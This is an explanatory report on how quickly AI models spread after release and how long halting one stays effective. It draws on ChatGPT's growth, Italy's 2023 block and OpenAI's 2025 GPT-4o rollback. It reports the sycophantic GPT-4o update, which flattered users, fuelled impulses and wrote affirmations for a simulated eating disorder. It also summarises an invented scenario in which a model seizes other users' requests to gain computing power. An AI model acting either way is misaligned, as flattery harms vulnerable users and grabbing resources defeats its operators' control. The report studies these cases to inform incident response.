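# How fast newly released AI models spread, and how long a halt stays effective

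## What a halt has to reach once a model is released

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, code or images. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but the tests miss some. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for handling incidents with models already in use, give several reasons: testing methods are still new, some misuse appears only after release, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its developers measured. When a serious danger is discovered after release, the developer or a government can order a halt, which is a decision to stop people using the model, either temporarily or permanently.

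Suppose a company launches a model on a Monday, and by Thursday outside researchers have shown that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's network. The company can switch off its servers that afternoon, which stops further requests but doesn't erase instructions that somebody saved on Tuesday. O'Brien and colleagues similarly say that once a user has received and circulated a pathogen design, containment of that incident has failed, though cutting off access can still prevent the next one. How much a halt achieves on Thursday therefore depends on diffusion, the spread of the model to users, software and computers since its release. The halt window is the time after release during which a halt would still prevent most of the harm it is meant to avoid.

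### How a model gets to its users

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's partners control. When someone types a question into Anthropic's Claude app, the app sends it to a data centre and gets an answer back, while the weights stay in the data centre. Other companies' software reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from programs. For example, an airline's customer-service bot might forward each passenger's question to OpenAI and display the reply. Each request carries the credentials of a customer's account, as *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) explains, so the developer can cut off one customer without affecting the others.

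Cloud companies also resell models. A bank that keeps its data with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can use Claude through the AWS service Bedrock. AWS runs the models there in separate accounts, which the developers can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A halt on Bedrock would therefore seem to need AWS's cooperation. Gateways are one step further from the developer. They pass requests to many models through a single interface, so a programmer who uses the gateway OpenRouter can switch to a rival's model by changing a name in a settings file.

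An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A university can install DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers, disconnect them from the internet and keep using the model, whatever DeepSeek decides. People also make derivatives, which are new model files made from the downloaded one. A law firm might train the model further on contracts and save the result under a new name. A quantised version is a derivative compressed to run on cheaper hardware, such as a laptop.

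A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. It loses all of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release.

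A developer can widen access to a model in stages, from internal use through hosted access to an API, before releasing its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the release of the weights as the step that cannot be reversed. Z.AI followed these stages with its model GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners examined first. It then widened access through an API and released the weights last. Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model at any point before it released the weights.

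Many people use open-weight models through a cloud service, where a block can be partly effective. AWS, for example, tells companies how to restrict DeepSeek's models in their own cloud accounts. The controls cover models that staff get through Bedrock and another AWS service, but not a copy that someone has imported or one that runs directly on a rented machine.

### Four things that "spread" can mean

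The spread of a model can mean that more people use it, that its users come to depend on it, that copies exist outside the developer's control, or that rivals release equally capable models. Each of these affects a halt differently.

Reach is the number of people who can use, or do use, a model at a given time, and greater reach raises the harm per day. For a fault that shows up in ordinary conversations, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the daily harm is roughly the number of users, times the share of conversations in which the fault appears, times the harm on each occasion. Doubling the users therefore roughly doubles the harm from a day's delay. For help with weapons or hacking, the number of users is a weaker guide, because a few capable people may account for most of the risk. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers of open-weight models into four groups, from ordinary users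 with off-the-shelf tricks to organisations with resources like a developer's own. If one professional team strips out the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users need only download it.

Dependence is how much businesses and people have built on a model and would lose if it were removed. The greater the dependence, the more damage a halt does. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people adopt models and put them to more sensitive uses, and they expect customers and shareholders to press harder against any restriction as it grows. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, and Meta its science model Galactica, within days of launch, before anyone had built much on them. Those cases may be a poor guide to halting a model that is built into thousands of other products. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

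The same dependence is a security issue for governments that host no leading developer. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

Companies can also become less dependent on any one model. They increasingly put routing software between their applications and the models, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that this may make it cheaper to change supplier. A firm with such software loses little when one model disappears. But the software can also make a halt less effective, because the firm can switch almost at once to a replacement, possibly one with the same flaw.

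A halt is incomplete once copies of a model are outside the developer's control. The host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, whereas users of an open-weight model have to choose to install the fix. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to roll back all the copies that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges, though, that ending service can make a model much less accessible even where it cannot stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their weights, can take files down. Tse and colleagues count these platforms and the companies that run the models for others as the main remaining points of control, but restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to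 derivatives that people upload again.

Hardware also limits who can use open-weight models. The largest need so much computing power that many people who could download one could not run it at full size. Quantised versions need less, so more people can run them. Copies of closed models can also end up beyond the developer's control if someone steals the weights.

A halt achieves little or nothing if users can switch to an equally capable rival model, a move known as substitution. Tse and colleagues reason similarly about release, arguing that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. By the same logic, withdrawing such a model removes little risk. This holds only if the rival matches the halted model at the dangerous task itself and has safeguards that are no stronger. A similar position in a general ranking does not establish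 that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the gap between leading open-weight and closed models had narrowed since January 2025, which leaves less time before a closed model has an open-weight rival that no one can control. Rivals also weaken the motive to halt. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious company would bear the cost of withdrawing its model while less cautious competitors took its customers.

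The four can grow at very different speeds. On its first day, a new model in a popular app may have enormous reach but almost no one who depends on it. A specialised open-weight model may have few users but a great many copies.

### Products and the models behind them

The model behind ChatGPT has changed many times since 2022 under the same product name. Most headline figures count the people who use the product in a week or a month, so they are a poor guide to how many of those people a particular model has reached. The product's audience overstates a new model's reach if the developer gives the model only to paying customers. But if the developer switches everybody over at once, the model gains the product's whole audience in a day, even though the product took years to build it.

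The distinction also affects how disruptive a halt is. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI went back to the previous version, and ChatGPT stayed open while it did so. Conversely, if a country blocks only the ChatGPT website, other software can still call the same model through the API.

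Traffic through APIs and gateways is a better guide to a model's adoption, since a program generally has to specify which model to use. Gateways can count each model's use in tokens, which are units of text of about three quarters of an English word. But these counts cover only each gateway's own customers, and programmers are not typical users.

### Detection, decision and execution

A released model keeps spreading while people detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the halt. Estimating the halt window means comparing the time these steps take with how fast the model spreads.

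Detection is complete when someone with the power to act learns of the danger. Developers can scan requests and answers automatically, retest a model after release, and gather reports from users, outside researchers and the press. O'Brien and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the real ones, and that a patient attacker can space out his actions so that nobody connects them. Developers may also see less when another company resells their model. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide for Bedrock customers, describes a setting under which AWS reviews content and the model's developer sees none of it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so it has to infer misuse from indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable closed models.

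Decision includes the time needed to confirm that an alarm is real, judge how serious it is and find somebody with authority. *Deployment corrections* illustrates this with an invented case. In the small hours, a model starts giving replies unrelated to customers' questions. An automatic limit suspends access for all but essential users, and by five in the morning the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The cause later turns out to be the model itself, which was taking over other users' requests to gain computing power. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults a playbook and orders a full shutdown without them, whereas a company without a playbook would presumably have waited until morning.

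It is hard to tell from outside how many companies have an incident response plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of its own arrangements, which include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing approaches to incident response do not fit the particular risks of the most capable AI, and calls for standard playbooks and exercises to test them.

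A government has to hear of a danger before it can order a halt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares reporting deadlines. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. None of these deadlines limits how long it takes someone to notice the problem, or how long an official takes to decide after receiving the report.

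Execution means switching the model off. This can be quick on the developer's own servers, but resellers and any partner that holds the weights also have to act. A hospital or power company needs a warning and an older model, ordinary software or people to fall back on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four had at least partial procedures for slowing a customer's requests, suspending the customer or retiring a version of a model. Retirement normally comes with advance notice and time to move, which suits routine replacement but would not help on the Thursday of the example. Ansari also rates these controls as inadequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines.

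### Responses short of shutdown

A developer that can only choose between full service and none has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before acting. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a range of "deployment corrections", of which shutdown is the most severe.

| Type of response | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
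| Limits on volume | Cap the prompts per hour, the calls the model makes to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications built on it |
| Limits on abilities or features | Filter the answers, shorten the text the model can take into account at once, or stop customers training it further |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions for single purposes, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
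| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine these measures and match them to the danger. A filter suits a model that gives out pathogen designs, because the harm comes from particular answers. A cap on volume suits a model used for disinformation campaigns, which need a large number of answers. In another of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, customers build autonomous agents on the model, and opposition forces use such agents to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the lower limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and the emergency services.

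Partial measures also have weaknesses. Further training can steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Reducing the amount of text a model can handle breaks any application that sends it long documents. If access is limited to an approved list, attackers could break into the approved accounts, so in a third invented case the company rejects that option and withdraws the model entirely.

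Much of this has to be in place before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to permit such restrictions and to make exceptions to any promise of uninterrupted service, so that a developer does not face pressure to restore a dangerous model. Developers also need to decide in advance when they would act. One developer's safety policy mentions returning to an earlier version, discontinuing a model and, as a last resort, removing it from the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults that policy for not specifying precisely what would trigger a withdrawal.

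O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their framework because nobody could enforce most of these limits on them. They do see a role for cloud companies, whose machines host most large-scale use of AI. They say such a company could detect a harmful model from any developer on its own hardware, help identify who is running it, and shut it off. The company could not shut off a copy on a private computer, and Ansari notes that no shared system exists even to monitor how such copies are used.

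## ChatGPT's growth from 2022 to 2026 and Italy's block of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website for anyone who opened an account. Because ChatGPT is a closed service, OpenAI could have switched it off at any time since. Its user figures give a rough idea of how many people a halt would have affected at each date. Italy ordered such a halt within its borders in the spring of 2023, and economists have studied the effects.

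### From one million users to 1.2 billion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 5 December 2022 that ChatGPT had passed one million users, five days after launch. The well-known figure of 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023 came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They estimated it from web traffic recorded by the measurement firm Similarweb, which put ChatGPT's visitors at about 13 million a day in January, more than double December's level. Converting daily visitors to monthly users requires assuming how often the same people return, so the estimate could be well off.

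OpenAI later reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), one of the studies of the Italian block. This suggests growth since January, because the January estimate of the same size counted everyone who used ChatGPT at least once in a month, and that total is easier to reach in a month than in a week.

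ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Search Engine Journal, summarising research by OpenAI, gives 400 million for February 2025 and 700 million for July. The number reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that it was still slightly short on 30 July 2026. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users the next day, though BNN Bloomberg points out that this total covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. Growth then picked up. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry, who said in early November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to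 1.2 billion users in two months. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews, citing Bloomberg) gives the latest figure, from 3 December 2026, as more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying.

### How long the user base took to double

Doubling times make growth comparable across periods of different lengths. The doubling time equals the length of the period times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. Between July 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT grew from 700 million to 900 million users, a factor of 1.29. That is 0.36 of a doubling in seven months, or one doubling in about 19 months.

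| Period | Users at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 to end of January 2023 | 1 million to 100 million (estimate) | 9 days |
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million | 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 million to 400 million | 6 months |
| February to July 2025 | 400 million to 700 million | 6 months |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 700 million to 900 million | 19 months |
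| February to July 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 33 months |
| September to early November 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 8 months |

The first row mixes total sign-ups with an estimate of monthly users, so it is only a rough guide. Rounding makes the later rows imprecise. If the true figure for February 2026 was 20 million higher or lower than 900 million, the 33 months could be between about 27 and 42. The last row depends on Fry's "two months". Counting from the announcement at the end of July instead would give roughly a year.

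Even so, the doubling time clearly lengthened from days to months and then, for a while, to years, though not steadily. Growth was faster in early 2025 than in early 2024, and it recovered in autumn 2026, when the service already had a billion users.

Whether the number of users doubles in nine days or in several months makes a very large difference to a halt. In ChatGPT's first two months, a regulator who waited a week would have seen the number of users grow by about three quarters. In the autumn of 2026, the same delay would have added about 2%. Nearly all the harm from that later delay would have fallen on people already using the service, so the speed of growth would have mattered very little. In absolute numbers, though, ChatGPT was growing faster that autumn, gaining about 23 million users a week against an average of about 12 million in the two months after launch.

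All of these figures count users of the product, whichever model was behind it at the time.

### Comparison with earlier technologies

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared ChatGPT with earlier household technologies. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster. On a line Epoch AI fitted to the data, the time needed to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending such lines to 2022, when ChatGPT launched, gives about eight years to reach 10% of households and ten and a half to reach 30%.

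Slightly under two years after ChatGPT's release, 10% of Americans used it weekly, and about six months later 30% did. Epoch AI estimated these shares by multiplying OpenAI's worldwide user figures by the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website.

The comparison has some problems, several of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It measures individuals against households. The fitted lines use only technologies that eventually reached 70%, most of them consumer electronics. Households also had to buy a telephone and wait for a line to be installed, whereas ChatGPT was free and its first users already had a computer and an internet connection. Other apps and websites are probably a fairer comparison. ChatGPT, which took two months to reach 100 million users, still grew faster than nearly all of them, with Threads and perhaps Pokémon Go as exceptions.

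ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than Facebook, which took six years according to BNN Bloomberg and eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The two sources probably count from different dates, since Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006.

### What a weekly user is

All these figures may overstate how much people rely on ChatGPT. In its regional statistics, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sends a single message in seven days as an active user, so someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who has ChatGPT open all week. The figures are also easy to misuse. Fortune converted 200 million weekly users into "roughly 800 million a month", which would be correct only if nobody used ChatGPT in more than one week of the month.

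The few available figures for daily use support the objection. Epoch AI used a count of 160 million daily users for March 2025. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February and 500 million in April, so between 32% and 40% of weekly users used it on a given day. Apparently, most weekly users could do without it on most days.

The number of messages is a better measure of exposure to a fault in ordinary conversations than the number of users. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports about 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 and 2.5 billion in mid-2025. A fault that appeared in one message out of 100,000 would have occurred 25,000 times a day in mid-2025. Dividing prompts by weekly users gives just under three a day per user in December 2024 and about three and a half in mid-2025, so most of the increase in prompts came from new users.

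Other evidence on intensity of use is mixed. Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI was processing 50 times as many tokens as in November 2023, while the number of ChatGPT users had grown only two and a half to three times. Epoch AI infers that tokens per user may have risen as much as twentyfold. But the token count covers all of OpenAI's systems, including requests from other companies' software, and longer answers would raise it even if nobody asked more questions. The Pew Research Center found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with such models. Gallup found that the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025.

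*The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (Epoch AI, 2025), a later survey of the evidence, reports that ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, only 6% more than in March. OpenAI found more growth when it followed individual accounts. After six months, people sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excluded people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, so it provides little information about those who signed up but never really started using ChatGPT.

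Payment may be a better sign of reliance than a weekly visit. About 5% of users paid in January 2024 and 4% in April 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. By December 2026 the share was at least 8%, if DoNews is right. That still leaves more than a billion people on free accounts, and some of them depend on ChatGPT for their jobs. In the American poll that Epoch AI commissioned, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only 18% said their employer provided a chatbot. An employer who doesn't know that staff use ChatGPT can't arrange a fallback for them, so a halt could disrupt offices that have no contract with OpenAI.

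### Italy's block in the spring of 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, 121 days after launch. It objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI carried out the order itself by disabling access for users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April. It had responded to the Garante's concerns by publishing a fuller notice about its use of personal data in training, giving people in Europe a form for objecting to that use, and starting to ask Italian users to confirm their age.

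The order stopped only the ChatGPT website, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on an OpenAI model, kept working in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky list the rival chatbots Claude and Bard as accessible too, although Google at that time offered Bard only in the United States and Britain. Programmers with a Copilot subscription could therefore replace ChatGPT more easily than most other people could.

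The halt window for part of the harm that worried the Garante had closed before ChatGPT was released, because OpenAI had already trained the model on people's data. Blocking the website in Italy could not remove that data from the model. The block could stop OpenAI from collecting more data from Italians' conversations and pressure the company to change its practices.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports an objection from Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting scholar who studied the block's effects, that the Garante had acted without consulting anyone affected or weighing costs against benefits. The objection is fair for a permanent ban but weaker for an emergency measure, because a two-month consultation would have taken as long as ChatGPT took to grow from one million users to 100 million.

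### What the block did to people's work

Because the block cut off all of Italy at once while neighbouring countries kept the service, researchers could compare how work changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same weeks. Two teams used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub logs the time of every public action.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first result while the block was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compared 1,786 developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure covers only the chance that a developer published a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The drop held only for developers who listed an employer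 or other organisation on their profile. Their other activity showed no statistically significant change, and the effect on releases had gone by the third working day.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that draft with a larger study of 36,358 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian developers did close fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other problems to fix.

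Less experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. This may be because beginners were slow to notice ChatGPT's wrong answers about code, which were common in early 2023, or because ChatGPT distracted them. The improvement in quality remains after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, but the increase in quantity becomes much less certain.

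Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the block, four during it and four after. During the block, productivity in Italy, measured as the total of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower than expected from the comparison with France and Portugal. Italian developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. After the service returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more than before the block. ChatGPT raised productivity most for novices, the group that Kreitmeir and Raschky found to be better off without it.

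Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's window of a few days was too short to capture how software gets made. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because they found an even larger fall, of 8.7%, when they restricted their own data to the first week of the block. The two studies also differ in their comparison countries and in how they measure output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a developer produced anything on a given day, but they also found no overall fall in the amount produced. On this evidence, the block had a modest average effect on programmers, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain over the first few days. The averages include developers who had never used ChatGPT, so the output of those who relied on it may have fallen considerably more.

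The block also seems to have affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI's help, which makes it more likely that the block was the cause. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

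Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an investment firm's summary of an earlier working paper by the same team, reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the block. The abstract of the published article does not repeat the figure. The effect seems large for the loss of one chatbot for four weeks, four months after its launch. Investors may have been pricing in the risk of stricter regulation.

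### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky collected daily data on Google searches for tools that can bypass such blocks in 25 European Union countries. They used the other countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for these tools without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches were 52 points above that estimate, on an index from 0 to 100. The difference then faded over three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Search interest returned to its old level once the block ended, according to Bonabi and colleagues.

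People may search for a tool without using it, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how many people used one such tool. Use of the standard version did not change significantly in Italy, but use of a less common version, which is harder to detect, rose by about 9% over the week. Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT, since people use these tools for many other purposes. Many employers forbid them on work computers, which probably made the block more effective in offices than at home.

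A block that stops nine out of ten casual users may still do little to stop a criminal who wants help with hacking, because he has a strong reason to spend an evening finding a way around it.

### What a national block can do

Italy's order worked quickly within Italy because OpenAI complied. Nothing changed outside Italy, and the four-week block had no visible effect on ChatGPT's growth. The service has passed 1.2 billion weekly users even though several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, had no access for years.

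An American order that closed ChatGPT only to people in the United States would also have left most of its users with access. The United States accounted for only 15.7% of visits to ChatGPT's website in the data that Epoch AI used in 2025, and by December of that year India had more than twice as many users as the United States. The audience has since become more international. OpenAI reports that most active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that growth since July 2023 has been fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

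A national block is therefore suited to preventing harms to users, such as misuse of their data or bad medical advice. It can protect most people inside the border while it lasts. It is a poor defence against people who would use the model to attack others, because they can work from a country where the service is still available and attack targets in the country that blocked it. Preventing such attacks requires halting the service everywhere, which only the developer, or a government with authority over the developer, can do.

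A national block can have effects abroad by putting pressure on the company. OpenAI made changes within four weeks to satisfy the Garante, and the objection form was available to people across Europe. But these changes to notices and account settings were easy to make, and OpenAI wanted to keep a European market. A regulator that demanded a different model, or the withdrawal of a profitable one, could expect more resistance. It would also have less leverage over a developer with little to lose in the country, or one whose weights people can download, as the Garante found when it later acted against DeepSeek.

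Blocking ChatGPT would probably cause more disruption now than it did in 2023. Italy acted when ChatGPT was four months old, and even then the block disrupted some people's work. A similar order today would cut off people who have had years to build habits and businesses around the service, although they could also switch to a rival much more easily.

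## Changing the model behind an existing service: GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 2025

A new model in ChatGPT can reach far more people in a day or two than ChatGPT reached in its first two months, because most people use the default model. When OpenAI changes the default, a user's next message goes to the new model without the user having to install or choose anything.

Two such changes in 2025 went badly. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a stronger model, and many users demanded GPT-4o back.

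### The April update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two published accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI did not expect them to notice much. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentions "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, and the company made no wider announcement.

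Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides praising users, the updated GPT-4o endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

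The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

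### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. An A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users on the new version with those of other users, also looked good. But the A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user cause harm.

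Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the update was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users of the test version came back more often. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. On either account, the company had some warning before the general release, when acting on it would only have delayed the launch.

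### From release to rollback

OpenAI's second account includes enough dates to divide the response into detection, decision and execution. It lists days but not hours, so the line between detection and decision is approximate.

| Stage | Dates in April 2025 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all users | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | About a day |
| Detection, from usage data and user feedback | Friday 25 to Sunday 27 | About two days |
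| Decision to correct the model and then withdraw the update | Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | A day at most |
| Execution of a quick correction | Late on Sunday 27 | Same night |
| Execution of the full rollback | Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | About 24 hours |

OpenAI made a quick correction by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. This did not require retraining or replacing the model, and OpenAI says it removed much of the harm. The full rollback took longer because engineers wanted to keep the service stable while they moved half a billion people's traffic back to the earlier version.

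Detecting the problem took the most time, and all users were exposed meanwhile. ChatGPT had about 160 million daily users in March 2025, according to the count Epoch AI used, so between 160 million and 500 million people probably used it before the Sunday-night correction. They would have sent at least 2 billion messages in those two days, even at the rate of 1 billion a day that TechRadar reported for the previous December. Some of those messages went to other models, and most of the rest were presumably harmless requests for recipes or computer code, but a rollback can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice.

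Stopping a new product early keeps the number of users small, but the April update reached its full audience by the second day, so each further day of delay added about the same amount of harm. A slower release would have helped, because an update given to 1% of users for a week would have reached about 5 million people. But OpenAI had already tested the update on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion, so a slow release also needs a measurement that can detect the fault.

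OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to announce even small updates. In June 2025 its automated monitoring of models in use detected a rise in flagged content from a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, and OpenAI began withdrawing that version less than a week after deploying it. The response was no faster than in April, but it did not depend on user complaints.

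### What the rollback left in place

The April rollback was easy partly because OpenAI had an earlier version ready and few people had grown attached to an update that was less than a week old. The Decoder reports that the earlier version, which dated from March, also had sycophancy problems.

OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble with ChatGPT. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), a republication of the New York Times investigation, reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had.

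The two-day detection time therefore applies only to the sudden worsening in April. A fault that develops over weeks of conversation with a small share of users is much harder to see in daily statistics, and OpenAI took months to respond to this one. Just before GPT-5 appeared, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By then, GPT-4o had been the default for well over a year.

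### Who received GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone logged in to a free or paid personal account, and for small businesses on its Team plan. It planned to make the same change for large companies and universities the following week.

The switch took longer than planned. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reported that both free and paying customers were still waiting for GPT-5 more than 24 hours after the launch. Altman blamed the scale of the change and said API traffic had about doubled in a day. People who used ChatGPT without logging in waited until 22 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, so a release to "all users" can leave out a group for 11 weeks.

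The launch also showed how few people change a default. ChatGPT had previously offered a menu of models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5 instead came with an automatic switch that turned on reasoning for questions it classified as needing it. Three days after the launch, Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as evidence of how rarely people had used the menu.

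Later launches have also spread quickly, but OpenAI decides which customers get each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, went only to paying customers. GPT-6 went to paying customers from 7 October 2026, and a different version of it went to free users from the next day. CTV News had reported that summer that OpenAI had more than a billion active users, so a fault in both versions could have reached most of them within about a week.

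### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Each personal account lost GPT-4o and several other models when it received GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that OpenAI gave no notice and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI let business customers on the Team plan keep the older models for 60 days. It also continued to offer GPT-4o through the API, so other companies' software kept working.

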